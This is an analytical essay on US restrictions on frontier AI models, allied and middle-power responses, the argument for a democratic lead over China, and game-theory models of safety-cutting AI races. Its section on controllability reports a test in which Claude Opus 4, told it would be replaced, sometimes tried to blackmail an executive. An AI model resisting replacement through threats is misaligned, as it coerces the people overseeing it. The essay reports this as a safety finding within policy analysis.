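Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to comparable American organisations before release, according to the Financial Times, as cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The company did not explain why it left out Britain. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called this a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more capacity than its American counterpart. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more such exclusions, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

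In late September the White House asked the leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to stop giving AISI their new models. It reasoned that American officials should be the first to test American systems, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that the White House had changed its mind by 11 October.

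Britain has no legal right to test these models, so it depends on the goodwill of the companies and Washington. The EU has a stronger legal position. Since 2 August its AI Act has let the Commission request access to models that pose systemic risks, according to Punto Informatico's *L'Europa mette alla prova Mythos 5 e GPT-6 Astra*. But if an American export order forbade a company to comply, the company would have to break American or EU law, or leave the European market.

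### Buying American with guarantees, or hedging

A middle power is a state that has real technical or economic weight but cannot match the United States or China alone. Britain, France, Canada, Japan and South Korea are all middle powers, and the June order left them with the same problem.

The easiest option for allies is to keep buying American models but ask for guarantees. The G7 discussed a scheme for "trusted partners" in June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In November the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan argued that Australia and the other Five Eyes countries, which share intelligence with the United States, should have priority access, according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*.

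How reliable a guarantee of access is depends on who gives it. Anthropic can promise a customer access, but its contract does not override an export order. The White House can also promise access, but between June and October it barred foreigners, readmitted them, tried to stop British testing and then allowed it again. An act of Congress would be firmer, but for now the Commerce Department can withdraw access whenever it sees fit.

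Allies can also make withdrawing access to American models more damaging to the United States. AI Frontiers recommends that Europe build data centres quickly, because American developers are short of compute. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity. A developer that served much of its market from European data centres would have a strong reason to lobby against restrictions. Anthropic is considering Australia, among other countries, as a second place to train its models, but American export law would still bind an American company there.

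Hedging means using American models while keeping alternatives ready. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere told Axios that governments were deciding to use American technology where they could and to "build around" the rest.

Open-weight models suit this purpose, but the best of them are Chinese, and China could stop publishing new ones. Mistral's Large 4 is European but further behind the best American models than the Chinese ones are. It is good enough for most office work but a poor substitute in cyber defence, where an attacker with a better model may find a flaw first.

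### The Oxford blueprint

The most ambitious answer is the Oxford blueprint, the 2025 proposal by Abecassis and colleagues for "bridge powers" to train a frontier model together. Their case needs four premises:

1. These countries cannot safely rely on American or Chinese models.
2. A frontier model costs more than any one of them can pay.
3. A group of them can pay for it.
4. The group can find enough chips, electricity and researchers in time.

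The June order made the first premise much easier to believe. The second and third are plausible too. If ten countries split the blueprint's projected $20 billion for a 2028 computing cluster equally, each would pay $2 billion, which a rich country can afford.

They would have to keep paying, however. The blueprint's projections imply that the price of a cluster nearly doubles every year, which would bring it to about $70 billion by 2030. The leading companies also spend on far more than one cluster. AI Frontiers puts Meta's capital spending for 2026 at $125 billion, more than Germany's defence budget, and describes its models as still worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If Meta cannot reach the frontier by spending six times the price of the 2028 cluster, a new partnership of governments probably cannot either.

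The fourth premise is the weakest. The other six G7 countries together have only about 5% of the world's AI compute, and it is scattered among them and already in use. New data centres would need chips, and the best are American designs that Washington can refuse to license, so the partners would still depend on the United States for the hardware meant to protect them from an American cutoff.

The allies have something to bargain with. Nvidia needs Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory as much as Europe needs Nvidia's chips. AI Frontiers therefore doubts that the United States can keep restricting its models while relying on its allies' components. But ASML would bear the cost of a Dutch threat to withhold machines, so the Netherlands would want compensation from the other allies.

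Adding South Korea or the Netherlands would bring in scarce technology, but each new member is another government that has to agree and another place the weights could leak from. The blueprint's precedents, CERN and Airbus, offer limited guidance because CERN's physicists publish their results and an Airbus design can sell for decades, whereas Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 after 12 weeks. France alone held up the EU's accession to Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration, for about that long.

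The partners are unlikely to match the best American models. Staying some months behind is more realistic, because Chinese developers have managed it under export controls. But China has about twice as much compute as the partners, and its developers may have relied heavily on distilling American models.

A joint model of that quality would limit the damage from a cut-off, even if members normally used American models. The partners could also deny the model to free riders. The blueprint is more convincing as a plan for a good backup than as a plan to reach the frontier.

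### Against China, or against dependence on the United States?

Middle powers took much smaller steps in 2026. Two AI companies, Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha, agreed to merge. The EU gained its legal power to request models, but had scaled down its plans for very large AI data centres and repeatedly delayed a law meant to speed up their construction.

Britain and Norway agreed on 12 November to explore working together on compute, military AI and the testing of advanced models. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* describes these as "potential areas" and commits no money to them. The partnership makes sense whichever foreign power the two governments fear, because Norway has clean energy and Britain has experienced testers.

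Japan and South Korea have the strongest bargaining position of the middle powers, because American chipmakers need their materials and memory. They have used it mainly to work more closely with Washington. Both signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, five months after the order cut off their citizens along with everyone else's. They are much nearer to China than Europe is, so they have more reason to tolerate an unreliable protector.

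Middle powers join the United States in Pax Silica to guard against a Chinese embargo on minerals. They also fear that the United States could cut off their access to its models, so they work with one another on an alternative. The case for a joint model would survive even if China ceased to be a rival, because Washington could still cut off access to Fable 5. Most of that case would disappear if Congress guaranteed allies permanent access to American models.

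## The case for a democratic lead

The most common justification for allied cooperation on AI is that democracies must be ahead of China when AI becomes powerful enough to change the balance of power. The margin by which developers in democracies are ahead of those in authoritarian states is called the democratic lead. The argument runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI will give the country that leads in it decisive military and economic power.
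2. The leader will also shape the rules for how the world uses AI.
3. Democracies will use this power better than authoritarian states.
4. Democracies can secure the lead if they cooperate and control exports of chips and chip-making machines.
5. Democracies should therefore combine to keep the lead.

The conclusion also depends on an assumption that the list leaves out, which is that the leader can control the AI it builds.

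### From Aschenbrenner's essay to the 2028 scenarios

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave a dramatic version of the argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compares superintelligence to the weapons that decided the Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had guided bombs, better sensors and early stealth aircraft, a technological lead he puts at 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, destroying over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and losing 31 of its own.

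China is only months behind in AI, so a lead in AI would give democracies a decades-long lead in weapons only if AI made military research much faster. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. If military research ran at ten times its normal pace, a lead of two or three years in AI would produce a lead of 20 to 30 years in weapons.

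He wants the democracies to have a lead of about two years, which would also give them time for safety work. Once its victory was clear, the United States would offer China a deal. It would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the most dangerous technology.

Dario Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, taking the term from a forthcoming paper by the research organisation RAND. The coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off giving up the competition.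 Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic illustrated the argument with two scenarios for 2028. In the good scenario, American policymakers have closed the loopholes in chip controls and disrupted distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China does not match the breakthroughs of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI companies find few customers outside a small group of autocracies. In the bad scenario, the loopholes remain and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster, and Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centres around the world.

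Anthropic's bad scenario is close to the present, since the best Chinese models are already only months behind. The scenario is bad mainly because of how widely China uses and sells its AI, so even in Anthropic's own account, having the best model is not enough. Every leading developer in the good scenario is based in the United States, which makes it more an American lead than a democratic one.

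Anthropic's scenarios pair strict controls with a large lead and weak controls with a small one. Anthropic does not consider a scenario in which controls tighten but China stays close, so the scenarios illustrate the claim that controls secure the lead but are not evidence for it.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei returned to the coalition and added conditions. Members would freely share chips and chip-making machines but deny them to adversaries. They would help defend one another against hostile AI, and each would have to reject AI-powered repression at home. Every member would remain sovereign, and ideally the whole world would eventually join.

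Amodei published the essay on 11 June, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The next day, Washington issued an order that cut its allies off from Anthropic's best models. On 17 June, while the order was still in force, Amodei told G7 leaders that cooperation should include access to frontier models and exclude China, as PYMNTS reported in *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called for an American-led coalition.

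Many of these advocates have money at stake. Anthropic sells AI models and, in its paper, asks Washington to promote exports of American AI. In *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, his testimony to a congressional committee, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) argued that the United States must win the race and also urged federal agencies to buy AI faster. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, and that critics accused it of stoking fear to limit competition. Aschenbrenner later founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University.

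The argument could be right even though Anthropic has a financial interest in it, and the company has also given up some business. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) testified for Anthropic that it had stopped serving firms anywhere in the world whose majority owners are in China or other restricted regions. But Anthropic's claims about how well export controls work need support from sources with less to gain.

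### Does a lead become dominance?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological lead large enough to let its owner dominate the world completely. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that advocates of racing rarely use the term. Amodei, for example, writes of "robust military superiority", a weaker claim.

Superiority often fails to make a rival give in. During the American atomic monopoly, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and built its own bomb. Amodei's entente would need to achieve more, because it is meant to get its adversaries to stop competing.

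China also has nuclear weapons, which could deter an attacker with better AI. Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, sabotage them with tiny drones, and build enough interceptors to stop any remaining missiles. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei accepts that nuclear deterrence may still work but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it. He adds that a country might take over others through surveillance and propaganda, without giving them a clear moment to retaliate.

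These replies show only that AI might bring decisive power. That possibility is serious enough to justify precautions with few downsides, such as refusing to sell China the best chips, but it is a much weaker reason to accept large risks to build superintelligence first.

Amodei's view of how fast a lead could grow has changed. In 2024 he expected AI to help build better AI, but thought the effect would be smaller than people might imagine because intelligence has diminishing returns. By January 2026 he was worried that the leader could use each generation of AI to build the next and become hard to catch. AI was by then writing much of Anthropic's code, so he had some reason to change his mind. But writing code faster is far from enough to produce new weapons, which someone still has to build and test. Some academics are more sceptical. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*,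 for example, compares predictions that AGI will overturn the balance of power to religious prophecies about the end of the world.

Getting close to dominance could also be dangerous. A country that expected to become defenceless within two years would be tempted to attack its rival's data centres before then. Aschenbrenner admits that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous", at least initially. His proposed deal is meant to remove that temptation, but China would have to believe that the United States would keep its promises once it no longer needed to.

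### Does the leader write the rules?

Clark told Congress that AI systems reflect the societies that build them. Anthropic had tested this by asking DeepSeek's R1 models to act as online content moderators. The models gave harsher ratings to posts that criticised a government for human rights violations, even the government of Saudi Arabia, India or the United States. If millions of people abroad used such a model, Chinese censorship could affect what they read. But this influence depends on how many people use a model, and the most widely used model need not be the most capable. Users can also alter open-weight models to remove such restrictions.

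A country can regulate AI without leading in it. The EU is far behind in AI, yet its AI Act gives it some legal power over the best American models. The United States leads, but in June 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei was still asking for a law that would make developers submit such models to independent tests. A lead gives a government bargaining power, but the government might not use it to make good rules, or any rules.

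If the leading democracies wrote the rules, most of the world would have no say in them. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a commentary for the Toda Peace Institute, complains that developing countries appear in Amodei's June essay only as recipients of benefits. Many of them have weak health systems and poor cyber defences, so they would suffer badly if someone used AI to make a biological weapon or attack infrastructure. Ryan also thinks a closed coalition would struggle to verify that countries outside it were following safety rules, because inspectors need access to places the coalition does not control.

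Amodei replies that countries join voluntarily, keep their sovereignty, and can qualify even if they are not natural allies. This partly answers the objection, but the coalition would deliberately make staying outside less and less attractive, and a poor country that needed AI for its hospitals might feel it had little choice. Consent would mean more if such countries helped draft the conditions before they had to accept them.

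Aschenbrenner and Ryan both appeal to the history of nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks the world accepted limits on their spread because the United States offered peaceful nuclear technology in return and backed the limits with its military power. Ryan emphasises that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors were meant for rivals as well as friends. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty, which supports Ryan, but it did so as a nuclear power with little to fear from the terms. Aschenbrenner wants to make an offer to a China that has already lost the race. The treaty is therefore a poor precedent for rules that one side writes after winning.

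### Would democracies use the power better?

Aschenbrenner trusts democracy because it lets people disagree, experiment and correct mistakes. He does not argue that democracies have better values, and says he does not know what the right values are. An authoritarian government with superintelligence could make its mistakes permanent. It could watch every citizen, detect disloyalty, and command robotic soldiers and police that would never mutiny.

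Anthropic makes a similar point about China, where the Communist Party already uses facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress people in Xinjiang. Such repression has always needed many human enforcers, some of whom may refuse an order or do the job badly, but AI could make these enforcers unnecessary.

Even in a democracy, AI could let a leader hold on to power without the cooperation of soldiers and officials. A president who wanted to ignore an election result would normally need thousands of them to go along with it. With an obedient drone army, a handful of people might be enough. The more decisive one thinks AI will be, the less one can assume that today's democracies will still be able to correct their mistakes after building it.

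Amodei recognises this danger. In his January essay he ranked democracies that are competitive in AI as his second-greatest worry, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies such as his own. He noted that safeguards against using the army and intelligence services at home were already eroding in some democracies. He argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He rejects domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. He would allow autonomous weapons only with great caution, and in June he called for a ban on their domestic use.

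Current Affairs, an American left-wing magazine, finds his division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies simplistic. It objects to giving powerful AI to the American military under President Trump, whom it accuses of invading one country and trying to starve another. Democracy protects foreigners less than citizens, because people in a country the United States attacks cannot vote out the American president.

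An advocate can accept all this and still prefer a democratic lead. American courts sometimes overrule the government, newspapers expose abuses, and voters regularly remove the ruling party. Chinese citizens have no comparable way to remove the Communist Party. That difference is enough reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one as long as the courts and elections keep working, but it doesn't justify trusting whatever a democratic government does with its lead.

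### Can controls secure the lead?

Export controls may push China to make its own chips sooner. When Nvidia cannot sell a chip in China, Huawei may get the order, and the revenue helps pay for Huawei's next design. China's quota for Chinese-made equipment also gives its toolmakers guaranteed customers.

Anthropic replies that Beijing's main chip programmes began before the controls and have not closed the gap. It also cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that access to American chips would have a huge effect and that imports would not slow China's efforts at self-sufficiency. If so, banning imports should not speed up those efforts much either. But the executive presumably wanted to buy the chips, so this is hardly neutral evidence.

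The production figures support Anthropic's position for now. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that 7-nanometre chips would be good enough and that China had a good chance of making enough of them within a few years. Two years later, Huawei's output of AI compute was still a small fraction of Nvidia's. Export controls may have sped up China's progress, but it may still be falling further behind in total output because Nvidia and its suppliers are growing too.

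Whether the controls are worthwhile therefore depends on timing. Amodei expects the critical period to come within the next several years, while China still cannot make frontier chips in quantity. If he is right, slowing China now makes sense even if it leads to a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s. If powerful AI takes 15 years to arrive, the allies may have used up their leverage too early.

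The controls also have to lengthen today's lead. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, the upper end of which is at least twice the average Chinese lag of recent years. It cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Epoch AI estimates that the ratio is already around seven to one, although the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. A rise from seven to 11 seems unlikely to lengthen the lead that much on its own. Much of the increase would have to come from stopping distillation, and sources disagree about how much Chinese developers depend on that.

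Aschenbrenner thought theft was the greater danger. He believed China could steal the key algorithms, or even the weights of a finished model, from poorly protected American companies. Chip controls would then achieve much less. A thief would still need chips to run the model, but not the far larger research budget that produced it.

Allied cooperation is also uncertain. Amodei wants members to share chip-making machines freely, while the Netherlands objects that ASML would lose sales under stricter controls. The June order gives allies reason to doubt that Washington will share its best models in return. The evidence so far suggests that controls can keep China short of compute for some years, but they have not yet produced a lead as long as Anthropic wants.

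### What if nobody can control the system?

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who also studies AI safety, attacked the entente soon after Amodei proposed it. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024) he distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either finishes. He thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race because companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If he is right, it makes little difference whether the first uncontrollable AGI is American or Chinese.

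Tegmark also thinks that an entente would virtually guarantee that China would race to AGI, and that both sides would then neglect safety. *Against Aschenbrenner* makes the related argument that the 2024 essay's account of a dangerous world makes such a world more likely.

Anthropic acknowledges that AI is difficult to control. Clark told Congress about an experiment with the company's Claude Opus 4 model, which acted as an assistant at a fictional firm. The model was given information that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, and in some runs it tried to blackmail him. Models from every other major developer behaved similarly in such tests. Clark concluded that winning the race was "necessary but not sufficient", and that the United States could manage such risks at home but not in China. Amodei considers a loss of control a real risk, but rejects the view that first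 principles show it to be inevitable or even probable.

The disagreement is partly about how to gain a lead. A coalition can speed up its own work or slow its rival down, and the entente was supposed to do both. Tegmark's criticism applies mainly to speeding up. The table uses invented numbers to show why. Without an entente, the democracies have a 60% chance of leading, and whoever leads has an 80% chance of controlling its AI. Either a faster programme or tighter controls on the rival would raise the democracies' chance of leading to 90%, but the faster programme would cut the chance of controlling the AI to 50%.

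| Strategy | Democracy leads and keeps control | Authoritarian state leads and keeps control | Nobody keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entente | 48% | 32% | 20% |
| Democracies speed up | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Democracies deny the rival chips | 72% | 8% | 20% |

Speeding up nearly rules out an authoritarian victory but makes a loss of control over AI more than twice as likely. Only someone who thought permanent dictatorship was worse than losing control to AI would choose speeding up over having no entente. The argument depends heavily on how much a faster pace reduces safety. If speeding up cut the chance of keeping control only to 75%, the democracies would lead and keep control in about 68% of cases, and Amodei's strategy would look much better.

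Denying China chips looks best in the table, but only because the numbers are based on the assumption that China would not respond by taking more risks. If it did, the chance of losing control would rise there too.

Tegmark wants countries to build "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control, and to hold back AGI until its developers can prove that it is safe. He wants numerical guarantees like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors, and thinks the United States and China would each require them out of self-interest. This would work if both governments were convinced that AGI was uncontrollable, but a government that thought its own engineers had solved the problem would have a strong reason to go ahead. Regulators also have no accepted way to calculate such a guarantee for a general-purpose model, so his standard could amount to an indefinite ban.

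A democratic lead could therefore still be valuable despite his criticism. The criticism shows that a lead is worth having only if the leader can control its AI, and that a coalition that gains time by rushing may lose more than it gains.

### A leading democracy that spies on its own people

A democracy whose AI is a year ahead of everyone else's could still hold elections on schedule while its government buys location and browsing data from private companies, records conversations in public streets, and uses AI to estimate every citizen's political loyalties.

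Amodei thinks that recording public conversations on a large scale would probably not violate the US constitution. American law also lets agencies buy personal data from companies and analyse it in bulk.

The surveillance in this case is an example of the great power that AI is claimed to bring. Export controls could still keep China behind. The claim that the leader shapes the rules also holds, but it now counts against the leader, because other governments could cite a leading democracy's surveillance to justify their own.

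The claim that democracies use the power better does not hold as stated, but a weaker version might. This country is still less dangerous than a one-party state if its courts can stop the surveillance or its voters can elect a government that will. But officials who know everyone's loyalties could harass opposition candidates and identify journalists' sources long before polling day. Elections would continue but would pose little threat to the people in power. Voters may also act too late, since American presidential elections are four years apart and the lead in this case is only one year.

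Allies would still have good reason to keep advanced chips from China, because surveillance in one country does not make it safer to help another country build surveillance systems. But they would no longer have good reason to give the leading democracy unconditional help in extending its lead.

Amodei's June proposal includes such a condition, requiring members to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he recommends for the United States. One of those is a ban on the bulk purchase of personal data, which was still legal when he wrote, so on a strict reading the United States would not yet qualify for the coalition he wants it to lead.

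Enforcing the condition would be even harder than meeting it. The other members could hardly expel the country that has most of the world's AI compute. They could withhold lithography machines or memory chips, but their companies would lose sales, and the members themselves might lose access to American models. They would have more influence if they insisted on the safeguards early, while the leader still needed their help to get ahead.

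### National advantage and alliance solidarity

Another argument often appears alongside the case for a democratic lead: Americans should want the United States to lead because it is their country. The Washington Examiner's *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race* relies mainly on this argument, warning that China wants to replace the United States as the world's sole superpower. Chhabra uses both arguments in one statement to the Senate. He begins with AI that reflects democratic values and later recommends ways to extend "American dominance".

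The democratic argument and the American nationalist argument lead to different policies. Under the democratic argument, it should not matter much whether the leading developer is American, French or Japanese. The US government should therefore welcome a European company catching up, whereas an American nationalist would regard that company as a competitor.

Alliance solidarity is the view that allies should help one another, however each is governed, because they have promised to and rely on each other for defence. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped to found NATO, and the other members still promised to defend it. The democratic argument bases a partner's claim to the coalition's best AI on how it is governed, so a partner that became a dictatorship would lose its claim, and India would have one even without a defence treaty.

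The American order of 12 June is easiest to defend on grounds of national advantage, since the government wanted to protect American systems first. Neither of the other arguments supports shutting out Britain, which is a democracy and a treaty ally.

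## When rivals cut safety: what the formal models show

A lead in AI is worth having only if the leader can control what it builds, so it matters how much safety a country gives up to get ahead. Testing a finished model for three months, or retraining it because the tests went badly, delays its release. If coming second means losing power to a rival, both sides have a reason to test less than they would alone.

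The winner of an AI race keeps most of the gains from coming first, but everyone suffers if an AI system escapes human control. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) describe a similar problem in ordinary business in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. Companies that deploy AI agents nobody has checked take the profits and leave society with much of the risk.

Researchers use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to work out when this pressure prevails. They give each player a set of choices and a payoff for every outcome, then look for an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Such models show how rational players would act if AI posed a given level of danger, but not how dangerous AI actually is.

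### More rivals and more knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first formal model of the problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

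A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so it gains εse/μ. But if it would have won anyway, it has only made a disaster more likely, which is an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so the teams choose that level, or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

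More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. When μ = 2 and enmity is at its maximum, two teams take every precaution, but five teams choose a safety level of s = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

Disaster is more likely when teams know more about each other's capabilities. If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team wins but sets its safety level at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake it. The closest races are therefore the most dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1.

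| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race safer, an exception to the general rule, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters enough. In that case the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five.

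Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, but real research also depends on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, include luck in a model of two states. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory very likely. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a few precautions gives a state a much better chance of winning.

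They also found that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. Two states may cut safety drastically if they discover they are close, but can relax if they discover they are far apart. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only four such missiles, when it had 40 itself. Better information might have slowed that race. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik showed Americans that they were narrowly behind, and President Eisenhower sped up a satellite programme he had neglected.

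These cases illustrate the theory but do not test it, because the researchers chose them to fit it. They do suggest that it would be wrong to conclude from the 2013 model that ignorance is always safer.

### When losing control is worse than losing the race

In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse than a rival's victory at the greatest enmity. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, dropped that limit. In their model, two states each decide whether to race to superintelligence or pause. Four quantities determine the result:

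- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of lost control, C, is how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how far luck can outweigh a lead in capability.

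In the model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, while one that pauses and wins has no such risk. The model yields four possible "worlds". In safe harmony, both states pause. In preemption, both race. In trust, each prefers to pause if the other does but to race if the other races. In subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

The formulas in the paper's appendix can be applied to two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1). If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory, for an expected payoff of 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's speed advantage is 0.15/0.1 = 1.5, and its chance of winning rises to 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 82%. After accounting for the risk of losing control, the racer's expected payoff is 0.695 − 0.1226C, which exceeds the 0.5 it would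 get by pausing only if C is below about 1.6.

Now suppose the other state is racing. Racing too is worth 0.425 − 0.15C, and pausing is worth 0.182 − 0.1226C. Pausing is better only if C is above about 8.9. The table shows a state's expected payoff at three values of C.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race | Pause | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
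| Pause | Race | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Race | Race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

At C = 1, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and here it leads to preemption. At C = 5, the states are in the world of trust, where mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria. At C = 10, each state would pause even if it knew the other was racing, because pausing makes it more likely that a careful state wins.

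Other researchers disagree about which of these games governments are playing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) treats the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma and criticises advocates of racing for implicitly assuming a prisoner's dilemma. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between two governments. The table shows that either paper can be right, depending on how bad each government thinks a loss of control would be.

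When one state has a lead, it may pause while the laggard races, which is an awkward result for supporters of a democratic lead. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice (Δ = 0.2). Both race if C is below about 1.4, and both pause if it is above about 3.6. Between those values, only the laggard races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

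So at C = 6, a clear lead makes both sides pause, while equals would pause only if they trusted each other. At C = 3, equals could agree to pause, but a laggard facing a clear leader would race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), which analyses when states deploy risky technologies, also found that the laggard's behaviour depends on how hostile the two sides are. If they are only moderately adversarial, the laggard does not use a risky technology until it catches up.

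Greater uncertainty and a smaller advantage for the winner both make pausing easier. If uncertainty doubles to σ = 0.2, the two thresholds for equally capable states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7 and uncertainty stays at 0.1, they fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

Despite the word "moratorium" in the title, a state that "pauses" in this model keeps developing superintelligence, but slowly, and can still win the race. If it wins, its superintelligence is perfectly safe, which no developer today knows how to guarantee. This assumption makes pausing look better, compared with reckless development, than it would if some danger remained.

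The figure of 15% is also uncertain. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which AI researchers estimated the chance of very bad outcomes, not how much risk racing adds. In one survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents put that chance at 10% or more. The model also uses a single number for both the danger of racing and the speed gained from it, although some precautions might be effective without slowing development much.

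Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear a loss of control, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the founding of national AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain. Both countries have since removed "safety" from their institutes' names. A joint pause would also depend on what leaders in Beijing believe.

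### A disaster that deters nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a shared risk might not make both sides stop, however terrible it is. In the model, first circulated in December 2025, two players are close to having AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy it before the other does. If the AI turns out to be unsafe, both suffer the same loss.

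Suppose deployment costs 10, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and each player would lose 200 in a disaster. A safe AI is worth 50, all of which goes to whoever deploys first. The first player's expected payoff is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 − 10 = −10. The second player gets none of the 50 but still bears the risk, so its expected payoff is −0.2 × 200 = −40. Each player would therefore rather deploy first, at an expected loss of 10, than let the other do so.

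Doubling the harm from the disaster to 400 changes the payoffs to −50 for going first and −80 for going second, so going first is still better by 30. The difference stays the same because the disaster harms both players equally. With the original numbers, going first beats going second whenever the AI is worth more than 12.5, but deployment brings a net gain only when the AI is worth more than 62.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", which widens as the disaster gets larger.

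This conclusion assumes that somebody is about to deploy. If neither player deployed, both would get 0, which is better than −10. A player who expected its rival to hold back would hold back too, and the size of the disaster would again matter. Tan contrasts this with a model by researchers at RAND, in which the players choose before the race begins and a large enough danger can make restraint stable. The result therefore applies to the last stage of a race, when each side has stopped believing that the other will wait, and does not prove that rational governments must reach that stage.

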